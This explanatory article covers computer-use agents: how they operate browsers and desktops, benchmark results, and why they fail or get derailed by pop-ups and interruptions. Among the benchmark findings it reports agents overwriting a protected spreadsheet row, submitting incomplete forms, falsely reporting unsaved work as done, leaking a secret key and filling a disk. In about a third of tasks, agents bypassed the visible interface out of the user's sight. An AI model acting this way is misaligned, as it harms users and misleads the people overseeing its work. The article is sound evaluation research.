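# Computer-use agents that act in a user's browser and email: reliability, error recovery and visibility to the user

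## What is a computer-use agent, and where does it do its work?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen and clicks, types and scrolls to carry out a request made in ordinary language. It works in the same websites and programs a person would use. A large language model chooses the actions, and ordinary software captures the screen and moves the mouse. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both sell such agents to the public. These agents can act inside accounts where the user is already signed in, so a mistake can send someone an email the user didn't intend. It therefore matters how often the agents finish the job, whether they notice when they haven't, and how much of their work the user can see.

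### The loop

The agent works in a loop. The software captures the current screen and sends it to the model along with the user's request. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point. The software performs the click, captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model. This continues until the model returns a final message or the software cuts it off. In OpenAI's sample code for developers, the cut-off is twenty model responses.

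Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put this cycle into notation. At time t the computer is in some state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which is only a partial view of that state, and combines it with the instruction i to choose an action aₜ:

aₜ ~ π( · | oₜ, i )

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The tilde means that the agent samples an action from the probabilities the policy assigns, so the same agent may click differently on the same screen in two attempts. The trajectory is the full sequence of screens and actions in one attempt, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on. As written, the formula describes an agent with no memory, which would forget an invoice number once it left the mailbox. Sager and colleagues therefore treat some memory of earlier screens as essential.

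When a model decides to click a submit button, that decision has to be converted into screen coordinates for the mouse. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company's first computer-use model, in 2024, did this by counting how many pixels the cursor had to move, a skill that took special training. Newer agents often write a short program instead. OpenAI recommends this for its GPT-6 Astra model, with code that performs a short group of clicks and keystrokes before the model checks the screen. This saves time, but later actions in a group can take effect before the model has checked the result of the first.

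### Screenshots and accessibility trees

Besides a picture of the screen, many programs can provide an accessibility tree, a list of their buttons, fields and labels that exists mainly so that screen readers can describe the program to blind people. A button in the tree has a role ("button"), a label ("Save") and an identifier, so the agent can press it without working out where it is on the screen.

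Cua makes software that connects models to desktops. Its driver returns both the accessibility tree and a screenshot because each has gaps. The tree can omit things or get them wrong, and games, remote desktops and apps that draw their own canvas may not provide a useful one. The screenshot shows what a person would see, but the model has to work out which parts are buttons.

Sager and colleagues favor screenshots. They argue that websites look more alike than their underlying code does, so an agent that relies on the code will break more often on an unfamiliar site. Their evidence, now old, comes from Mind2Web, a benchmark drawn from real websites. Agents that read only text stayed below 10% in papers from 2023 and 2024, while an agent using the vision model GPT-4V reached up to 38%. Products can use both methods. Anthropic's Chrome extension, for example, requests permission to read a page's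 text and to take screenshots.

Neither view is enough to tell whether a click did anything. Cua's driver marks an action as confirmed only when it can read the change back through the accessibility tree. Some desktop apps and web pages display typed text that the underlying program never accepted. For those, the driver returns "unverifiable", and the agent should then look again.

### Hidden state

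A field that shows one address while the program holds another is an example of hidden state, which means facts about the computer or account that the current screen does not show. Suppose a user corrects a total in a spreadsheet, forgets to save, and asks an agent to email the file to a colleague. The screen shows the right total and never indicates a problem, but the agent attaches the file saved on the disk, which still has the wrong total.

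The gap arises because the agent works from screenshots. A screenshot typically shows the program in front, whereas the computer's full state includes every running process, every stored file and, for a website, whatever is on the company's server. Screenshots can also miss brief events. Anthropic compared Claude's view to a flipbook, a series of stills that can miss a short-lived notification. Sager and colleagues found that most research agents take a screenshot only after their own actions, on the assumption that nothing else changes in between, which is wrong if a new email arrives mid-task.

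An agent can often uncover hidden state by reloading the page, opening the settings, or checking when the file was last saved. But each check takes a step, and the model must first infer that something may be hidden. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, quotes the researchers behind OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, who list recovering hidden state among the four things that gave agents the most trouble. Claude Opus 4.8 performed best in those tests, which Clark covered in July 2026. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success, and its sample programs do this with separate code that inspects the page, without relying on the model's answer.

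### One task, step by step

The example from here on is a single request: "find the March invoice in my mail, correct the billing address on the supplier's website, and reply to confirm". The user's firm has moved, and the invoice still has the old address. A consequential action is one that is hard to undo or that reaches other people, such as sending, paying, deleting or submitting.

| Step | What the agent does | Consequential? |
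|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the mailbox for the supplier's March invoice | No |
| 2 | Opens the invoice and reads the account number and the old address | No |
| 3 | Opens the supplier's website, where the user may have to sign in | No |
| 4 | Finds the page with the billing details | No |
| 5 | Types the new address into the form | No |
| 6 | Saves the form | **Yes**: it changes the supplier's records |
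| 7 | Reloads the page to check which address the site now holds | No |
| 8 | Drafts a reply to the supplier | No |
| 9 | Sends the reply | **Yes**: it reaches another person |
| 10 | Tells the user that the task is done | No |

Most of the work is harmless reading and typing, and the two risky actions are single clicks. Some websites, though, save a field as soon as the cursor leaves it, so step 5 already has the effect of step 6. The request also never gives the new address, so the agent has to find it, perhaps in the signature of the user's recent emails. If it picks the wrong address, the result will be wrong even if every later step goes smoothly. The statement in step 10 is the completion claim, and the user may have little else to judge the result by.

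### Three places of work

Where the agent runs decides which accounts it can touch and what the user sees.

The agent may run in a remote browser on the provider's machines, as it does with ChatGPT's cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says this browser keeps its own cookies and has no access to the tabs, saved passwords or existing logins in the browser on the user's device. For the invoice task, the user would sign in to the supplier's site through a secure form that hides the password from the model, and do the same for the mailbox unless ChatGPT already has a direct connection to it. Those sign-ins last until they expire or the user clears them, so the agent can build up access to more of the user's accounts over time. By default, the user sees progress reports in the conversation and can ask for a link to take over the browser. The agent keeps working after the user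 shuts the laptop.

Websites may block a cloud browser. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, could not get it to work in Safari on his Mac. Some sites' security measures kept him from logging in, and at other times the screen froze when he tried to take over. On his iPhone, he got past a CAPTCHA by hand after several challenges, and the agent then fetched and analyzed the data he wanted.

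An agent in the user's own browser avoids most of this, because the user has already logged in. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Chrome extension both work this way. The invoice task might need no sign-in at all, but the agent can also reach whatever else those logins open. OpenAI warns in *Computer Use*, a guide to its Codex app, that sites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account, so the supplier would see the address change as the customer's own. The user can watch the agent work, because Claude's panel stays open beside the page and OpenAI's extension puts the tabs it opens into a group with its own color. The user doesn't have to watch, though, since Claude's panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude works continuously and pauses only when something needs the user's approval.

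Both companies also build a browser into their desktop apps, which is a compromise between the two. It runs next to the conversation, where the user can follow along, and keeps separate logins. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to Chrome when a task needs their existing sign-ins. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, users can import their sign-ins from a list with banking and email at the top. Every site starts selected, and users must clear any they want to leave out.

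An agent that operates programs on the user's own machine, in background windows, has the widest reach. It can use the mail program itself, local files and any other app the user approves. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox" (sealed-off area) between Claude and these applications. Claude needs permission for each app, but one app can open another. Clicking a link in the mail program can launch Chrome even if the user never allowed Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

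On macOS 15 or later, Claude works in the background by default. The user keeps control of the pointer and keyboard, and Claude asks before it first takes over the full screen in a session. According to Cua's documentation, its driver lets an agent share the user's desktop by sending the "press" command straight to a button through the operating system's accessibility functions, so the window doesn't have to come to the front. Some programs ignore this kind of input, so the driver briefly brings their windows to the front and then restores whatever the user had open. Otherwise, the agent's windows stay behind the user's.

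### Clicking, or asking the service directly

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat clicking as the fallback. Many services have a programming interface, which lets a program send a structured request ("send this text to this address") and get a structured answer back. The companies' products offer access to these interfaces through connectors, apps or plugins. Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and only then the screen. Anthropic says that pulling messages from the messaging service Slack takes seconds through a connector, while finding them by clicking takes much longer and goes wrong more often. OpenAI tells users to prefer a connected app when it supports the task.

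Part of the advantage of an interface is that it removes some guesswork. A request to the mail service can return the invoice itself, whereas a click returns a new picture that the model has to interpret. But clicking works with more systems, because many supplier portals and office systems have no connector and an agent that can use a screen doesn't need one. For the invoice task, the agent would probably use a connector for the mail and clicks for the supplier's website. The user could then watch the address change on a screen, but not the reply.

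WebMCP, a proposed web standard, is an approach in between. It lets a web page provide tools directly to an agent, and each tool works only while that page is open. OpenAI supports WebMCP in its desktop app.

### From the 2024 beta to the desktop

Anthropic released the first public beta of computer use for a frontier model to developers on October 22, 2024. The company's announcement, *Introducing computer use* (2024), described the feature as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Working from screenshots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on the original OSWorld benchmark, where people generally score 70–75%. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone.

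OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025, with Operator, an agent that worked in a remote browser and was available to Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) listed user takeover and confirmation among its safeguards. That July, the company folded Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode". In October 2025 it launched Atlas, a browser in which its agent could open tabs and click on the user's behalf. In July 2026 the company set August 9 as Atlas's last day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension.

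By then the agents could also work on the user's desktop. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), dated March 23, announced that subscribers could let Claude control their mouse and keyboard and assign it tasks from a phone. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), dated April 16, announced that several agents, each with its own cursor, could work on one Mac while the user does something else. On August 25, OpenAI enabled its cloud browser to work on sites that require a login. Claude also had a background mode by September 3, according to Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026).

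## How often do these agents finish the task, and why do they fail?

Computer-use agents now finish short desktop tasks more often than the people they were compared with. But even the best agents usually fail at tasks that take a person an hour or two. This evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose results are mostly checked automatically.

### Two minutes or two hours

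*OSWorld* is a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on the benchmark in 2024. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024, but still collected about 300 reports of problems. In July 2025 it released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, and current scores are for that version.

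In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, which means it failed about one short task in seven. The human reference is 72.4%, according to gentic.news. An agent from Intelligence Indeed scored 90.2%, but it could write code as well as click. Steel, a site that tracks reported scores, listed a top score of 86.1% in October. Scores have risen quickly from 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 and 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. Most of these figures come from a single run, so a gap of a point or two means little.

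In June, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), with 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, fill in an outdated reimbursement site, find the receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The researchers host their own copies of 31 web services, including email and banking, so every agent starts from the same accounts. In some tasks the agent can also ask a simulated user questions. This user is a second language model given a fixed set of facts.

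At the end of each task, the grading software checks the files and accounts against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. Full completion means passing every checkpoint. The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent passed, with some counting more than others.

The best agent in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where the tasks are shorter and there are fewer ways to lose a point.

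A partial score of 54.8% is less useful to the user than it sounds. If the agent corrects the billing address in the invoice task but never replies to the supplier, it has done most of the work, but the user still has to find out what is missing. Partial scores also hide differences between agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tied on partial credit (49.5% and 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks in full and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each workflow it finished.

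### The newest scores

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have roughly doubled since June, but their exact level is unclear. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed. The same leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 5 at 31.4%, with the same effort setting and click batching, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading, so the two results may come from different releases, but that is a guess.

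The other scores below come from Snorkel AI's board and from Steel, which also notes how each company ran its test.

| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's own team, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Partner's board, top row |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Partner's board, same settings |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Maker's own run, modified tasks and grading |
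| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Partner's board |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Maker's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | Maker's own run, offline part of the test |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not listed | 69.2% | Maker's own run, offline part, best of three |

A headline number can be either a partial score or a full-completion rate. Steel ranks models by partial score, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, charts full completion. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel lists both figures as partial scores, so the 72.6% does not mean that Astra finishes 73% of its tasks. On the evidence so far, the best agents fully complete between 30% and 45% of these workflows.

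Neither leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of model capability. Snorkel AI's site lists them at 46.9% and 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long professional tasks. However, the OSWorld 2.0 team found that graphical software was the main tool in only 34% of that benchmark's public tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models operate software by clicking and typing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

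### The same agent on a different system

OSWorld-Verified runs on Linux, which few office workers use. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers 300 tasks: 48 on each of six platforms, and 12 workflows that combine a desktop with an Android phone. The tasks took people an average of about 68 steps and a little over three minutes, so they are much closer in length to OSWorld's tasks than to OSWorld 2.0's. The people in the comparison had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before.

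| Platform (tasks) | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (48) | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Linux (48) | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| macOS (48) | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS (48) | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Android (48) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Web (48) | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Desktop with phone (12) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
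| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

With only 48 tasks, one task moves a score by about two points, and chance alone could shift a score near 50% by about 14 points in either direction, so the order of the models on any one platform doesn't mean much. The desktop-and-phone row is even less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's 83.3% there is ten successes out of twelve, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first overall only because the average gives those twelve workflows as much weight as 48 tasks elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in total, 201 to Claude Opus 5.5's 200.

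The shortfalls on macOS and iOS are too large to be due to chance. People did about equally well on every platform, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 95.8% on Linux and 18.8% on iOS. A high OSWorld-Verified score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do on a Mac, where Claude's background mode runs.

The Web row is the closest to the browser work in the invoice task, and two of the three models beat the people there. But 180 of the 300 tasks in OS-Omni use applications that the researchers built, such as a mock bank and a mock shop. These don't need real user accounts, so the agent avoids the kind of login trouble Voorhees had with ChatGPT's cloud browser. However, the agents had only screenshots, and a product that can also use connectors or the accessibility tree may do better on the same job.

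### What length does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how an agent can look reliable on short tasks and unreliable on long ones. A tool call is one instruction from the model to the software, such as a click or a keystroke. Suppose that every call in a task has to go right, that each has the same chance p of going right, and that the calls don't affect one another. The chance of finishing a task of n calls is then

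P(success) = pⁿ

An average OSWorld task takes about 30 calls. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318. If each call is 99.5% reliable:

0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86  and  0.995³¹⁸ ≈ 0.20

An agent that makes one bad call in 200 would hardly bother someone who uses it for short errands, but it would fail four out of five long tasks. To finish 86% of tasks that take 318 calls, it could make only about one bad call in 2,100.

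These results are very close to the measured scores of 86.0% and 20.6%, but that is partly luck. The scores come from two different models, Claude Fable 5 (86.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (20.6%). Opus 4.8 also averaged 482 calls per task rather than 318, and the formula predicts 9% for 482 calls. GPT-5.5 used only 150 calls per task, for which the formula predicts 47%, but it finished 13.0% of tasks.

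The calculation's assumptions are also wrong. Errors are not independent, because an early mistake, such as a wrong billing address, carries through every later step, and agents sometimes correct their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 2% of its calls and repairs three quarters of them has the same rate of lasting errors as one that makes a mistake in 0.5% of its calls and repairs none. The calculation illustrates why longer tasks are more likely to fail, but it doesn't explain the scores.

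In the measured results, agents completed a smaller share of longer tasks. The *OSWORLD 2.0* paper sorts tasks by how long a person would need. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model tested got above 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and all scored zero on tasks longer than that.

Still, 20–24% is a low score for the shortest tasks. Only 11% of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents, which the researchers define as an average partial score above 0.7. Some short tasks need quick reactions or a close look at a picture, which people do without effort. Allowing more steps doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

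### Doing it right every time

Someone who gives an agent the invoice task every month needs the agent to succeed every time. Benchmarks usually report the average success rate for a single attempt, which can't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this in April by running the same OSWorld tasks repeatedly. Their main metric, written Pass^k, is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

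C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes, and Pass^k is its average over all tasks. An agent that gets a task right in two runs out of three scores 2/3 for k = 1, 1/3 for k = 2 and zero for k = 3.

Agent S3, an agent framework using GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On the other tasks it completed at least once, about 42% of the total, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same instructions, so a buyer would learn very little from a demonstration on one of them.

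In a separate set of three runs per task, GPT-5 succeeded on an average of 57.6% of attempts and got 45.4% of tasks right all three times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 70.2% and 61.2%. If GPT-5 had the same 57.6% chance of success on every task, it would have gotten only 19% (0.576³) right all three times. The actual result was much higher because an agent gets some tasks right nearly always and others almost never.

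Unclear instructions were part of the problem. The researchers rewrote each task to specify what counted as success, without adding details that would make it trivial. GPT-5's all-three rate rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, improved less, from 35.7% to 38.2%. In another experiment, a simulated user looked at a failed run, explained what was wrong and let the agent try again, up to five times. Kimi reached 63.4% with these explanations and 49.6% when told only that it had failed, so the explanations helped beyond the extra attempts.

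These gains are probably larger than a real user would see, because the rewritten instructions drew on the scoring program, which a user can't consult. Users also often haven't decided exactly what they want until they see a result. But the experiment suggests that some "unreliable" runs followed reasonable readings of a vague request. The invoice request is vague in this way because it leaves out the new address.

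The agents also chose different plans in different runs, and some plans were more reliable than others. To test this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared earlier successes and failures, drew up a plan from them and gave it to the agent for its next runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs had risen from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude received incomplete feedback because it often solved tasks with code, which made changes their judging tool couldn't detect.

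Turning off the randomness in how a model picks its words made two smaller models more consistent but made a third, a version of Qwen, less consistent. All three still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, of the kind that happen all the time in a real browser, the share of tasks Claude solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

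All of these models are older than those now at the top of the leaderboards, so the percentages are probably out of date. The distinction between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly still applies, and repeated success matters more to a user.

### Why they fail

OSWorld 2.0 reviewed trajectories from all the models it tested and found that the agents failed in five recurring ways, rarely because they couldn't click or write code. The analysis was careful, but it wasn't an experiment, so it can't establish which fix would raise the scores most.

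Agents lose or miss information. In one task, the agent processes purchase orders in a workbook while requests arrive in a team chat. While it reads one request, a new message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In both runs the information was available, but the agent worked from an incomplete or outdated understanding of the task.

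Sometimes the information really is missing, and then the agent should ask. In a task about a DS-2019, a form for a US student visa, the application lacked financial evidence that only the user could supply. The weaker agents submitted it incomplete, although they could have asked the simulated user. Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks test whether agents ask for missing information, so it can't show how often they fail to. Still, the result fits the repeated-run study, in which agents did much better once someone had clarified what the user wanted. In the invoice task, the user could answer a question about the new address in a few seconds, while a wrong guess would end up in the supplier's records.

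Agents also fail by acting on an outdated screen. In a hotel booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The model sees the close button in the screenshot and correctly decides to click it, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. Reasoning harder about the screenshot doesn't help, because the failure comes from the delay between looking and clicking. Sending several clicks at once reduces the number of such delays. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 rounds of looking and acting instead of 191, and it completed slightly more tasks (20.6% against 18.5%). But batching wouldn't help with a moving pop-up, because the model checks the screen less often.

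Agents' weak knowledge of workflows shows up most in specialist software. Agents given an engineering drawing of a support bracket read off the dimensions and built a 3D model that looked plausible, but its exact geometry was wrong. In a video task, they worked out the edit from a few still frames and missed the timing of the transitions. This weakness matters more for a supplier's unfamiliar accounting portal than for email and web forms, which agents know well.

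Agents also don't always check their work. In the expense claim, the agent reads the rules on account codes, checks the bank charges and submits the report, but the saved claim can still have wrong fields or missing documents. Sometimes the agent notices a problem and carries on with its original plan anyway. Checking took up about 10% of the agents' activity, and recovering from errors and repairing them took less than 7% for every model. Shen and colleagues found a related failure in OS-Omni, where the screen looked right but the agent had never saved the change. An agent that stops there will wrongly report that the task is done.

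Finally, agents lose track of details during long tasks. They gather a detail early, keep it only in their own condensed notes and no longer have it when they need it hundreds of steps later. In the expense claim, Claude Opus 4.7 carried most of the evidence through a long series of screens but had lost the exact daily allowance and attachment details by the time it submitted. OS-Omni had more serious errors, including one agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice and another that made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. The test's design may have contributed, since by default the agents received only the current screenshot and their three most recent steps.

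Most of these failures involve hidden state. For three of the models, the researchers attributed a failure to a particular difficulty only if the agent had reached that difficulty and failed because of it. The agents were weakest when they had to infer unstated facts, track many items, settle conflicts between sources or keep up with changes. These weaknesses are a problem for email work, where new messages keep arriving and contradict old ones.

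An agent can complete a task and still cause damage that the score doesn't measure. In a separate safety check, the researchers saw an agent upload a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting site, along with a secret access key in one of the files. Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. In about a third of the tasks they examined for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent at some point bypassed the visible interface, so a user watching the screen would have missed part of what it did.

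## What happens when an unexpected screen appears?

An unexpected screen is one the agent did not plan for, such as a pop-up, an expired login or a crash. When researchers make such screens appear during a task, agents fail noticeably more often, while people do almost as well as they do without them. The damage depends on what the screen requires. Closing a cookie notice takes one click, but after a crash the agent has to work out which parts of its work were lost.

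### Five kinds of response

Suppose the agent is on the supplier's website in the invoice task and is about to correct the billing address.

| What appears | What the agent should do | What happens if it just closes the window |
|---|---|---|
| A cookie notice or an advert | Dismiss it | No harm, since the form is still there |
| A page that is still loading | Wait | There is no box to close, and closing the tab loses the form |
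| A crash or a lost connection | Repair it: reopen or reload, then check what survived | The new address may be gone |
| A request for a password, a code from the user's phone or a CAPTCHA | Hand over to the user | The agent stays signed out and can't save |
| A warning that the new address will end the user's tax exemption | Stop and ask | Depending on the site, this drops the change or lets it through |

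An agent that closes every pop-up will look competent most of the time, because cookie notices and adverts are so common. The habit is most dangerous when the pop-up is a warning, which may look just like an advert, with a box over the form and an X in the corner. If the warning is that correcting an address will end a tax exemption, the user who asked for the correction might no longer want it.

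*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found seven common interruptions in recordings of volunteers' everyday computer use: adverts, cookie notices, slow pages, lost connections, login pages, CAPTCHAs and clicks that had no effect. Its test therefore lets an agent answer "wait" or "human" (to ask a person to step in), as well as click and type. The seven interruptions don't include warnings that would change what the user wants.

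### Recorded tasks and live ones

In Yang and colleagues' test, the agent sees a recorded screenshot, names its next action, and then sees the next recorded screenshot regardless of its answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *D-GARA* that this makes interruptions too easy to handle. A pop-up inserted into a recording adds only one step, and the recording then moves on to the correct screen even if the agent gets that step wrong. In a live task, a wrong click may open the settings or close the app, and the agent has to find its way back.

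D-GARA, which first appeared in November 2025, interrupts agents during 152 live tasks in eight Android apps, including shopping, maps and social media. The software reads the text on each screen and triggers an interruption when certain words appear. In a map app, for example, it shows a request for permission to use the phone's location. If the agent accepts, the phone jumps to the settings, and if it refuses, the app closes. Other interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, update prompts and crashes. After every action, the software checks whether the app has reached the goal, so an agent can take a detour and still pass, but it fails if it declares the task done too early.

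| Model | Without interruptions | With interruptions | Net tasks lost (of 152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 35 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 17 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 50 |

The average drop is 17.5 percentage points. UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI are open models trained specifically to operate screens, but their performance also fell, and AgentCPM-GUI's fell the most.

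Chen and colleagues also report how often agents solved a task again with an interruption after solving it undisturbed. GPT-4o solved 105 tasks undisturbed but only 67% of them again when interrupted, failing the other 35. That percentage probably overstates its fragility, because GPT-4o also solved 22 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one. A low-battery warning can hardly have helped, so much of the change in both directions is probably the run-to-run inconsistency that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured. The net loss of 13 tasks is a better estimate of the harm.

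Live tests can still be too easy. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) criticizes both GUI-Robust and D-GARA for keeping the task's state fully visible at every step. If that criticism is right, neither benchmark measures how agents handle brief notifications that screenshots can miss.

### Boxes the agent can close

Agents could easily dismiss many of D-GARA's interruptions. An update prompt, for example, had the buttons "Install Now" and "Close", and agents usually chose "Close". Chen and colleagues then ran a version with only the harder option, so the agent had to go through the installation and return to its task. Two models had learned to dismiss interruptions and mostly failed when they couldn't. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% of the tasks it could do undisturbed when there were two buttons, but only 41% when there was one. AgentCPM-GUI fell from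 82% to 9%.

On the web, too, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button correctly. Agents did worse in a desktop test, *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026), which applied nine disturbances to the 369 OSWorld tasks: pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles, overlapping windows, accidental clicks, minimized apps, a lost network connection and a login check.

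| Model | Undisturbed | Average of the nine disturbances | Pop-ups | Login check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 18.1% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 9.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 12.8% | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.2% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
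| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

(The averages that Sun and colleagues print are slightly higher because they include the undisturbed run.)

The average drop ranges from about one to six points. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best model in the table, pop-ups, login checks and a changed resolution each cut the success rate by more than half, while subtitles and stray marks lowered it by less than two points. Sun and colleagues found in its trajectories that it clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering the button it needed. After an accidental click opened a menu, it switched to dealing with the menu and stopped creating the requested file. When a window disappeared, it treated the disappearance as the result of its own last action.

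The general models scored too low to show reliably how much the pop-ups hurt them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only about 16 of the 369 tasks (about 4%) when undisturbed, so a difference of a few tasks would greatly change the size of its drop. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 14.9% on OSWorld, also from screenshots, so the test setup probably held these models back. The pop-ups may also have been more tempting to click than ordinary adverts, since the paper's example shows the words "Please click" and a pair of screen coordinates.

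Interruptions affected UI-TARS-1.5-7B much less in a milder test. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 300 OSWorld tasks with one interruption each, such as a notification, a dialog or a second person briefly opening a folder. Its success rate fell from 22.7% to 20.3%, a loss of seven tasks. But a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so an interruption lowered the score only if all eight failed because of it. The drop would probably be larger for a user who runs the task once.

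### Slow pages, lost connections and crashes

Waiting and repairing are harder to test with a pop-up, so Kara and colleagues put software between the agent and the website. This software could delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work. They ran GPT-4o on three sets of web tasks.

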